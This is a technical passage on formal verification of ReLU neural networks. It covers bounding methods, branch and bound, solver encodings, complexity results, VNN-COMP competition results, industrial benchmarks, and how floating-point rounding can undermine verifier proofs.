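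A method called CROWN extends this calculation to deep networks by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU with the upper line if its coefficient is positive and with a lower line if negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang feed the outputs of the same two ReLUs, z₁ and z₂, into a second layer. Its first neuron receives z₁ + 3z₂. Interval bounds give this sum a range of 0 to 8 and linear bounds give 0 to 7, while its true maximum is 6. Since the sum is never negative, the next ReLU is stable and adds no error. The second neuron receives −z₁ + 2z₂, which the linear bounds put between −2 and 4, so its ReLU is unstable and needs its own bounding lines.

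The choice of lower slope can greatly affect the bound. For a *lower* bound on y in the original example, a slope of 1 on both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁, and so y ≥ −2. A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a poor choice can make the bound loose but never wrong. The upper bound on y depends only on the upper lines, so α-CROWN cannot improve on 3 either.

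### Splitting into cases

On each side of its bend, a ReLU is exactly a straight line. *Branch and bound* uses this to remove the approximation where it does harm. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard procedure, which in outline is:

1. Compute a bound for the current case. If the bound proves the property there, close the case.
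2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and replace the case with two new ones, in which the ReLU's sum is positive and negative respectively.
3. Continue until every case is closed or a counterexample turns up.

If a case is still undecided once every ReLU's input is fixed to one side of zero, the network is linear in that case, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints) determines exactly whether the property holds.

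For the property y ≤ 2.5, the procedure runs as follows:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Its maximum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on the first ReLU |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | close |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split on the second ReLU |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | close |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | close |

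The three closed cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2, and the property holds.

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5 gives linear bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves the property with three cases. However, input splitting alone can never prove the stricter property y ≤ 2. No matter how small the boxes get, the one with x₁ = x₂ = 1 at its corner contains the bend of the second ReLU, where the upper line always leaves the bound slightly above 2. Splitting on the ReLUs proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

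Each case adds a condition, such as s ≥ 0, that the bound should take into account. Solving a linear program for every case would do this, but slowly. A further extension, β-CROWN, instead adds βs to the upper bound. The bound stays valid for any β ≥ 0 because s ≥ 0 in that case, and the program tunes β together with the slopes. These steps reduce to matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques.

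### Exact encodings

Another approach is to translate the network into constraints for a more general solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the usual encoding of an unstable ReLU with input s and output z, which needs one switch variable δ:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ s − l(1 − δ), δ is 0 or 1

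The constraints force z to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal s when δ = 1. This encoding is exact, so the solver finds the true maximum of y, which is 2.

MILP works much like branch and bound. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the two constraints that contain it then gives z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line again. When the solver later fixes δ at 0 or 1, it splits on a ReLU. The encoding also needs the bounds l and u in advance, and tight bounds can make it much faster to solve.

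Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues used to check the ACAS Xu networks, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming to handle ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time.

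A search for y = 2.6 might begin at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with both ReLU outputs set to 1.3. Both outputs are wrong, since ReLU(0) = 0. Raising both sums to 1.3 would require x₁ = 1.3, which is out of range. Lowering one output to 0 would require the other to be 2.6, above its maximum of 2. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repeated repairs like these have failed, so it may never need to split on most ReLUs.

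| Method | Sound | Complete | Answer for y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | unknown (bound 4) |
| Linear bounds (CROWN, α-CROWN) | yes | no | unknown (bound 3) |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | yes | yes | proved |
| MILP | yes | yes | proved |
| SMT (Reluplex) | yes | yes | proved |

The "yes" entries assume exact arithmetic and a verifier without programming errors, and real tools do not automatically have either.

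### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because every other problem in NP can be translated into them. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

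Katz and colleagues published a proof of this for ReLU networks in 2017, but it had gaps. It used the counterexample itself as evidence for a "yes" answer, without limiting how many digits the counterexample might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof by instead using a list of which side of its bend each ReLU is on. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can finish the check in polynomial time.

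The other half of the proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute "or", and "not a" is just 1 − a:

or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

A network that adds up the results of n clauses can output n only if all the clauses can be true together. (The full construction has extra ReLUs that force the inputs to be 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the question remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

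Later work has ruled out some ways around this result. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still unknown. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise of about 0.0005 is added to every weight. This suggests that the difficulty does not come only from delicate coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy.

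All of these results concern the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, no method can do essentially better than a brute-force search through every linear piece of the network. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has on the order of n^(hd) pieces. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, pieces. Katz and colleagues still got answers to most of their queries on these networks.

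Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify. NP-completeness also does not weaken a proof once a verifier has found it. Developers may still struggle to plan, because they have no general way to know before running the tool whether it will finish in an hour or not at all.

### Where the time goes

The number of unstable ReLUs is probably the best predictor of how much computation a proof needs. With U unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may have to check as many as 2^U cases. At 10,000 cases per second, checking all of them takes less than two minutes for 20 unstable ReLUs and about three and a half years for 40.

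That number depends on the input region as well as the network. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, both sums in the example stay positive, so y is exactly 2x₁ and the verifier has nothing to split. This is why proving local robustness within a small distance of one image is much easier than proving a property over a whole ODD.

Deeper networks are harder to verify, because loose bounds in early layers make the ranges in later layers too wide. The verifier then treats many ReLUs as unstable even though no input in the region takes them across the bend. The number of inputs matters most to verifiers that split the input region. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2 to the power of about 150,000 for a small colour image.

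Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights fill about 4 GB, but computing linear bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 GB. On other wide networks, splitting the weights across two GPUs cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes used most of the memory, and this technique does not split them.

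### Getting more out of each bound

A bound that fails to prove a property still contains information. In the example, the linear bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 means that any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have x₁ above 0.5. The verifier can discard all other inputs and recompute. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, each sum lies between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8(s + 0.5), and the new bound is:

y ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4

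That proves the property with no case split at all.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of "clipping" to α,β-CROWN, using the conditions from earlier splits as well as the output bound. This reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some benchmarks. Clipping has to be fast because the verifier repeats it for every case. The paper's GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds.

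*Cutting planes* carry information from one case to the others. Suppose the verifier closes a case and finds that it needed only two of the conditions, namely that ReLU 3 is active (its sum is positive) and ReLU 8 is inactive. No counterexample anywhere can then combine these two states. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general inequality that α,β-CROWN uses. With r = 1 for an active ReLU and r = 0 for an inactive one, it reduces here to:

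r₃ − r₈ ≤ 0

This removes a quarter of all combinations at once. The fraction removed shrinks quickly as a cut includes more conditions, and a cut with ten conditions removes less than a thousandth.

Other constraints link the outputs of several ReLUs. In the example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input, and a verifier given this constraint would need no splits. The upper lines can't express it because each describes only one ReLU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) relaxes several neurons jointly to obtain tighter bounds of this kind. Choosing which neurons to group is difficult because a layer of 256 neurons already has 32,640 pairs.

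### Choosing where to split

The order of splits can decide whether a proof finishes. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests several candidate splits, two levels deep, before choosing one. One version counts the other ReLUs that become stable on each side of a split, a and b, and scores the split as ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes five on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8, because it leaves one of the two new cases almost as hard as the original.

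In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combining lookahead with one of the standard heuristics raised the number of solved problems in one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. In another benchmark, lookahead cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66 but raised the time for an easy one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already looked one level ahead. Its average times fell by 15% to 24%, and it solved only two more problems across six networks.

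Ren and colleagues fix several ReLUs at once, then search back for the earliest point at which the case is settled. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 image-classification problems.

A program can also use a learned policy to choose which ReLU to split. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning that solved more problems than Marabou's built-in heuristics, with the clearest gains on hard ones. Davis and colleagues object that earlier learned policies need training in advance and tend to suit only problems like those they were trained on. This is a mild drawback for safety evidence, because the two cases of a split cover every input whichever ReLU the policy picks. A bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, so the policy itself needs no assurance.

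### Proving a network in parts

Engineers verify large conventional programs one component at a time. The equivalent for a network is to cut it after some layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), and to find a set A of intermediate values for which two smaller properties hold:

for every x in P, h(x) is in A
for every v in A, g(v) is in Q

Together these prove the original property. This is *assume-guarantee* reasoning, because the second proof assumes what the first guarantees.

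The hard part is choosing A. Suppose the example is cut just after its ReLUs. If A is "both outputs are between 0 and 2", the first proof is trivial, but the second fails because the outputs could add up to 4. If A also requires their sum to be at most 2.5, the second proof is trivial, but the first is as hard as the original problem. A useful A has to lie between these extremes and have a shape simple enough for a verifier to handle.

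In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong et al. (2025) start with a candidate for A and refine it step by step, passing each smaller problem to an existing verifier. This also reduces peak memory use. On 7 networks and 140 properties, their tool verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers. This gain is much larger than better splitting has brought, though the set of networks is small.

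A network is easy to divide between layers, but its layers do not correspond to subtasks as a program's modules do. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test for whether a network can be divided into components that preserve its behaviour. When a network passed, using its components made verification scale better. If developers could design networks to pass such a test, they might also regain some of the traceability that conventional software has.

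### Training networks to be easier to verify

Because unstable ReLUs make verification slow, a developer can discourage them during training. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss for each unstable ReLU, equal to the smaller of |l| and u, which measures how far the range is from lying entirely on one side of zero. Both ReLUs in the example would have a penalty of 2, the largest possible for a range of that width. Earlier work used a penalty based on the product of l and u, which is negative only when the ReLU is unstable, and reported considerable speedups in MILP verification. Such penalties can reduce accuracy, because a network needs ReLUs whose inputs change sign to represent curved functions.

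This direction may suit safety-critical industry better than faster verifiers do, because developers could make verification time a design requirement. A developer might divide the ODD into boxes and require that no box has more than 20 unstable ReLUs. Branch and bound would then need at most about a million cases per box, and the developer would know this limit before starting the proof. Coding standards for safety-critical software already forbid some constructs, such as recursion, partly so that engineers can bound memory use. It is unclear whether a network can meet such a limit over a whole ODD and still be useful. This is more likely to work for functions with a handful of inputs than for those that process camera images, which would need an unmanageable number of boxes.

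## How large and realistic a network can be verified?

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verification tool on the same problems. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The largest network had 138 million parameters. A manufacturer can infer little from this success rate or network size about what it could prove about its own product, because the difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the property being proved and how much of the input range it covers.

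### What the competition measures

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related problems) sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Teams choose among three rented cloud machines that cost the same. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used a machine with a single 24 GB graphics processor. The results therefore reflect minutes of work on modest hardware, whereas a manufacturer seeking approval could spend months on much larger machines.

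A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels out 15 correct ones. There is no bonus for finishing early. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that its best tool gets 100, which stops a benchmark of a thousand problems from outweighing one of a dozen. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, but a score of 100 on a benchmark only means that no other tool did better on it. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN got 100 for solving 38 of 60 problems.

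A counterexample counts as a success for the tool, even though it means the network failed. Of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples.

### Which problems the tools solve

About a third of the problems (1,080) concern small networks that classify sentences, with about 4,000 parameters each. Another 1,075 concern image classifiers, and 490 come from aircraft, road vehicles, power grids and control systems. The rest cover object detection (72), malware detection (150), database and video-streaming software (194), and artificial tasks built to test or compare verifiers (312).

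α,β-CROWN solved all the sentence problems and 488 of the 490 from aircraft, vehicles, grids and control systems. Of the 209 problems it failed to solve, 200 were about image classifiers. Its results on ten of the 24 benchmarks are shown below.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
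| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Lattice networks (artificial) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
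| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

As the traffic-sign row shows, a network can do well on tests and still fail properties. The best of those networks correctly classified 96% of the German signs in its test set, but no tool proved any robustness property for any of them.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The benchmark for VGG16, a well-studied image classifier, has only 18 problems. The number of image values allowed to change ranges from one to all 150,528. Nearly 124 million of VGG16's 138 million parameters are in its last three layers, which make the file large but add few ReLUs because they contain only about 9,000 neurons.

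The region of inputs matters even more. Each sum in VGG16's first layer covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the layer has 64 sets of weights, called filters. Changing one value in the image therefore affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million sums. All the other ReLUs in that layer receive a fixed number, so they are stable. The change affects more sums in later layers, but the verifier starts from a tiny region.

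The artificial lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. Several tools solved all 32 problems. The drone benchmark uses a network with just 275 parameters. The tools must check that an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, keeps falling, so that the drone returns to its target state. This has to hold across a whole band of states, not just close to one example. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved all 80 drone problems, but no other tool proved any of them.

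The size of network that can be verified also depends on which input changes are allowed. The VGG16 benchmark specifies in advance which pixels may change. An attacker who could pick any three pixels in a 32 by 32 image would have about 178 million choices. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes an exact verifier for changes to any small set of inputs, but tests it only on networks with up to some thousands of neurons.

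The vision transformers are the opposite of VGG16, with few parameters and many verification failures. A transformer compares every part of its input with every other part, an operation called attention. Attention multiplies together numbers that both depend on the image, whereas the layers described so far multiply such numbers only by fixed weights. Suppose a and b can each be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a verifier needs a flat surface that lies above the product ab. The surface must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it is also at least 1 halfway between them, where the product is 0. The error there is therefore at least 1, and such errors build up over the many products in a transformer.

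The benchmark's proposers therefore made the transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard operation with one that is easier to verify. On a ten-class task, the two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of test images correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 robustness properties, each allowing every image value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, 123 is the safer figure, because the proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples and the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof.

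### How fast the tools are improving

ACAS Xu allows the longest comparison over time. In 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA List, took less than six seconds on almost every problem and about 25 seconds on the slowest. Better algorithms and the move to graphics processors contributed to the speedup, and developers have had years to tune their tools on these exact problems.

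The speed is progress, but it applies to the same 45 small networks and ten properties. A new benchmark in the competition's secondary track has 50 problems on ACAS Xu networks, labelled as monotonicity checks. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether these failures matter for collision avoidance.

The change from one year to the next is harder to measure. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition that used the same machines and scoring and had seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. VGG16 and the power-grid networks moved from the secondary track to the main one, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. α,β-CROWN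 won in both years. Its developers reported in 2025 that their new clipping method could cut the total time for proofs about Lyapunov functions by more than half.

These changes suggest that more teams can now attempt hard problems, but not that the networks are getting bigger. The largest network in 2026 came from a benchmark introduced in 2022.

The totals cannot fill this gap, because the share of problems solved depends on how the proposers chose them. A stricter filter would lower every tool's score even if the tools stayed the same. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines linear bounds with a quick search for counterexamples, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, including 149 of the 150 on malware detection. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, because the proposers had already removed the images that linear bounds could handle.

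Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 in the main track. Developers have good reason to contribute problems that test the limits of their tools, but they are unlikely to include networks that no tool can load. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, now has only two of its original four models. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of tuning and adding benchmarks that track progress from year to year.

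### Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts

In the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) project, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on an aviation function, and they published a report in April 2023. The function estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing or hydraulic pump, from a series of sensor readings. With a good estimate, an airline can replace the part when it is nearly worn out instead of at fixed intervals. The estimate could also inform pilots about the part's condition during flight.

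Collins has supplied three networks for this function to the competition. They are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the data. The properties are of three kinds:

- *Robustness*: the estimate stays within set limits when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
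- *If-then*: whenever the inputs are in certain ranges, the estimate is in an expected range.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The networks therefore failed more than a quarter of the properties, though some of these failures may be harmless because the benchmark deliberately includes large changes.

The proofs also don't show how accurate the estimates are, so testers still have to measure that. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around points picked at random from a test set, and a network that always gives the same answer could satisfy both, as in the insulin-pump example. The if-then properties could rule out such a network, but only in the input ranges that somebody has specified.

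Collins describes checking correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that there is no unintended functionality. For conventional software, traceability and structural coverage provide much of the evidence for this. Local proofs can replace only a small part of that evidence, because each rules out unwanted behaviour only around one point, leaving the space between points unexamined.

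The case is stronger for giving certification credit to local proofs in place of robustness tests, because a proof covers every input near the chosen point. Local proofs would also supply the evidence the FAA wants about sensitivity to small changes.

### Setting the generators on a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly solve AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's physical constraints. Exact solvers are slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand. A prediction may be close to the best solution and still overload a power line.

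The power-grid benchmark has nine such networks and checks four requirements:

1. The power entering each connection point equals the power leaving it.
2. The flow on each line stays within its thermal limit.
3. Each generator stays within its output range.
4. The voltage at each point stays within its permitted range.

The verifier must prove that the worst violation of a requirement stays below a stated tolerance for every load near a given starting profile. Line flows involve sines and cosines, which the property language lacks, so the proposers built the physics into the network file as extra layers. The tools therefore have to verify the prediction and the physics together.

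Among the industrial benchmarks that several tools can handle, this one shows the widest gap between tools. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems, while PyRAT solved 40 and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, solved 19. The proposers had adjusted the load changes and tolerances until a simple search found no counterexamples. Three tools still found six, which is good evidence that verifiers can find failures that ordinary testing misses.

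The same adjustment weakens the 62 proofs as safety evidence. The benchmark's tolerance depends on roughly what the networks can achieve, whereas a grid operator would base it on what the equipment can withstand. The proposers also acknowledge that the load changes do not exactly follow physical laws. The largest grid in the benchmark has 201 loads, each with two inputs (active and reactive power), while a large national grid has thousands of loads.

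### Transformers and very large networks

The National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the models used for perception. The competition's transformers support this judgement, although VGG16 seems to contradict it. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. It also compares more than five million pairs of image patches per picture, while they compare a few thousand at most.

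Using more graphics processors is unlikely to close a gap of that size soon. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran one of the competition's transformers on two processors. Its weights take up 0.3 MB, but verification used about 1,020 MB on each processor. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the adjustable slopes alone needed about 1.5 GB. Splitting the calculation as well as the weights halved the peak memory for one very wide network but loosened the bounds in deeper ones.

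Computing time limits verification as well as memory does. The number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, so a verifier with a thousand times more computing power may handle only about ten more unstable ReLUs.

Verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes this approach to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). It tries to prove that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that encode the text change slightly. Tight bounds on all 50,257 outputs would take too much computation, so the method computes them only for a shortlist and uses a cruder bound for the rest. The experiment covered 50 samples for each size of change. Larger changes will require tighter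 bounds.

Also in September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values intended for large GPT models. Such work shows that researchers can now attempt to bound the outputs of transformers with over 100 million parameters. It does not yet make useful safety proofs feasible for a perception transformer of that size, because the proofs cover only small changes to individual examples.

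### Is size the real obstacle?

Many researchers see scalability as the main obstacle to verification. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call it "the central obstacle" for networks inside control loops, where a verifier has to follow the network and the vehicle together over many time steps. Exact methods become too slow for large networks, while faster methods are often too imprecise to prove anything. The competition results fit this view, since nearly all the unsolved problems involve images.

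Faster verifiers would achieve little if they only proved the same narrow properties for larger networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in MetaRoom, a benchmark for cameras on indoor robots, but the properties only cover camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. Vibration alone could easily move a real robot's camera further than that.

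Which obstacle matters more depends on the product. For functions with only a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, the tools are already fast, and engineers would gain more from better properties that cover the whole ODD. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, shows that such broad properties can be verified for small control systems. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and define a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The property has to hold over the entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

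Both obstacles matter for cameras, and solving one makes the other worse, because a property that allows realistic movement covers a much larger region of images.

One possible solution is to describe the region by something other than pixels. A benchmark based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera places an image generator in front of the control network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Each region then covers a range of positions and conditions instead of small changes to one photograph. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs. However, the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce.

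Assurance practice would probably change if somebody did this for a landing camera, using a network as large as engineers would install. The proof would have to cover every approach within stated ranges of distance, angle and light. No verifier can establish that the generator's images match those from real cameras closely enough for the proof to carry over, so the developer would have to show this separately.

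## Does a proof hold for the code that runs?

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with unlimited precision, but the computer in an aircraft or an insulin pump rounds almost every result. A proof about the ideal network is therefore evidence about the product only if their outputs never differ enough to break the proven property. An error in the verifier could also make the proof wrong.

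### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision (64 bits) about 16. Because the computer rounds after every step, the order of the steps can change a sum. In double precision:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

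If a network adds these three numbers and the product using it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.6, only one of the two orders of addition sets off the alarm.

Programmers often don't choose the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next. A frozen network is guaranteed to give the same output for the same input only if its code also adds in a fixed order.

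Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. An insulin pump that used this function could fail a strict monotonicity check, though a dose that falls by less than a ten-millionth of a unit would harm nobody. The property should therefore allow a small tolerance.

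Ordinary rounding differences are about this small, so they can flip a decision only when the network's score is very close to the threshold. They can still invalidate a proof, because a proof covers every input in a region, including any where the property only just holds.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

An attacker can make the differences as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden neuron that detects how the computer does its arithmetic. The simplest version computes:

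16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The answer is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 16,777,217 and so loses the 1. The rest of the network uses this answer as a switch. A classifier of handwritten digits labeled 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

Other versions detect the order of addition. One of these networks, on the same graphics processor with the same software, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. The version that is hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, a huge number and the negative of that number. The total is 512 if the ones come first and 0 if the huge number comes first, because each 1 is then lost to rounding.

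Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images. All of them failed on the network that detects precision and on the hardest network that detects order. The verifiers had correctly bounded the outputs of the ideal network, which Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require bounds on everything the deployed code might output.

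Earlier attacks were narrower. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the verifier's solver, and Jia and Rinard's (2021) attack required the verifier and the product to use different precisions.

For most industrial products, these attacks are more a security problem than a safety problem. Training is very unlikely to produce a weight of 16 million next to its exact negative, and a simple scan would find such a pair, although an attacker could probably build up the same value from smaller weights over several layers. None of the environments tested triggered the hardest network. But a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier should not treat a proof about the ideal network as protection against sabotage.

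### Leaving room for rounding errors

Developers can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter bound than the requirement. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.01, a developer who needs y ≤ 2.5 can prove y ≤ 2.49 for the network in exact arithmetic.

The developer then needs a limit on the rounding error. A textbook result gives one for a neuron with n inputs, whatever the order of addition:

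error ≤ about n × u × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 50 inputs whose products have absolute values that sum to 100, the limit is about 0.0003. For the neuron that detects precision, the limit is about 6, so a verifier that included this term would not have missed a difference of 1.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact worst order is NP-hard, and they expect practically sound verifiers to need either strong assumptions about the computer or a prohibitive amount of computation. That may well be true of tight bounds, but a crude bound takes little computation and might be good enough for a network the size of ACAS Xu's. In a deep network, a crude bound can become too large to be useful because each layer passes its error on to the next. Some fast convolution methods also do different arithmetic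 rather than just reordering it, so they need their own bounds.

*TAO* (2025) uses limits of this kind, together with measured error ranges, to check results from different machines without requiring every bit to match. The measured ranges are tighter, but they cover only observed errors, so they cannot support a proof.

Developers of safety-critical products have an advantage because they can fix the processor, compiler, precision and order of addition. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows exactly the same steps as the deployed code and rounds each bound outwards. However, fixing the order slows the computation because it gives up much of the benefit of parallel hardware.

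Quantisation causes much larger differences. To save memory and power, developers often store weights as 8-bit integers, which can represent 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. Rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by up to 0.004. In a neuron with 50 inputs between −1 and 1, the sum can then shift by up to 0.2, over a thousand times the limit for single-precision rounding in the same neuron. A proof about the original network is then of little use, so the developer should verify the quantised one. Conveniently, its integer additions give the same total in any order, provided no sum grows too large for its storage. Szász and colleagues suggest such fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness.

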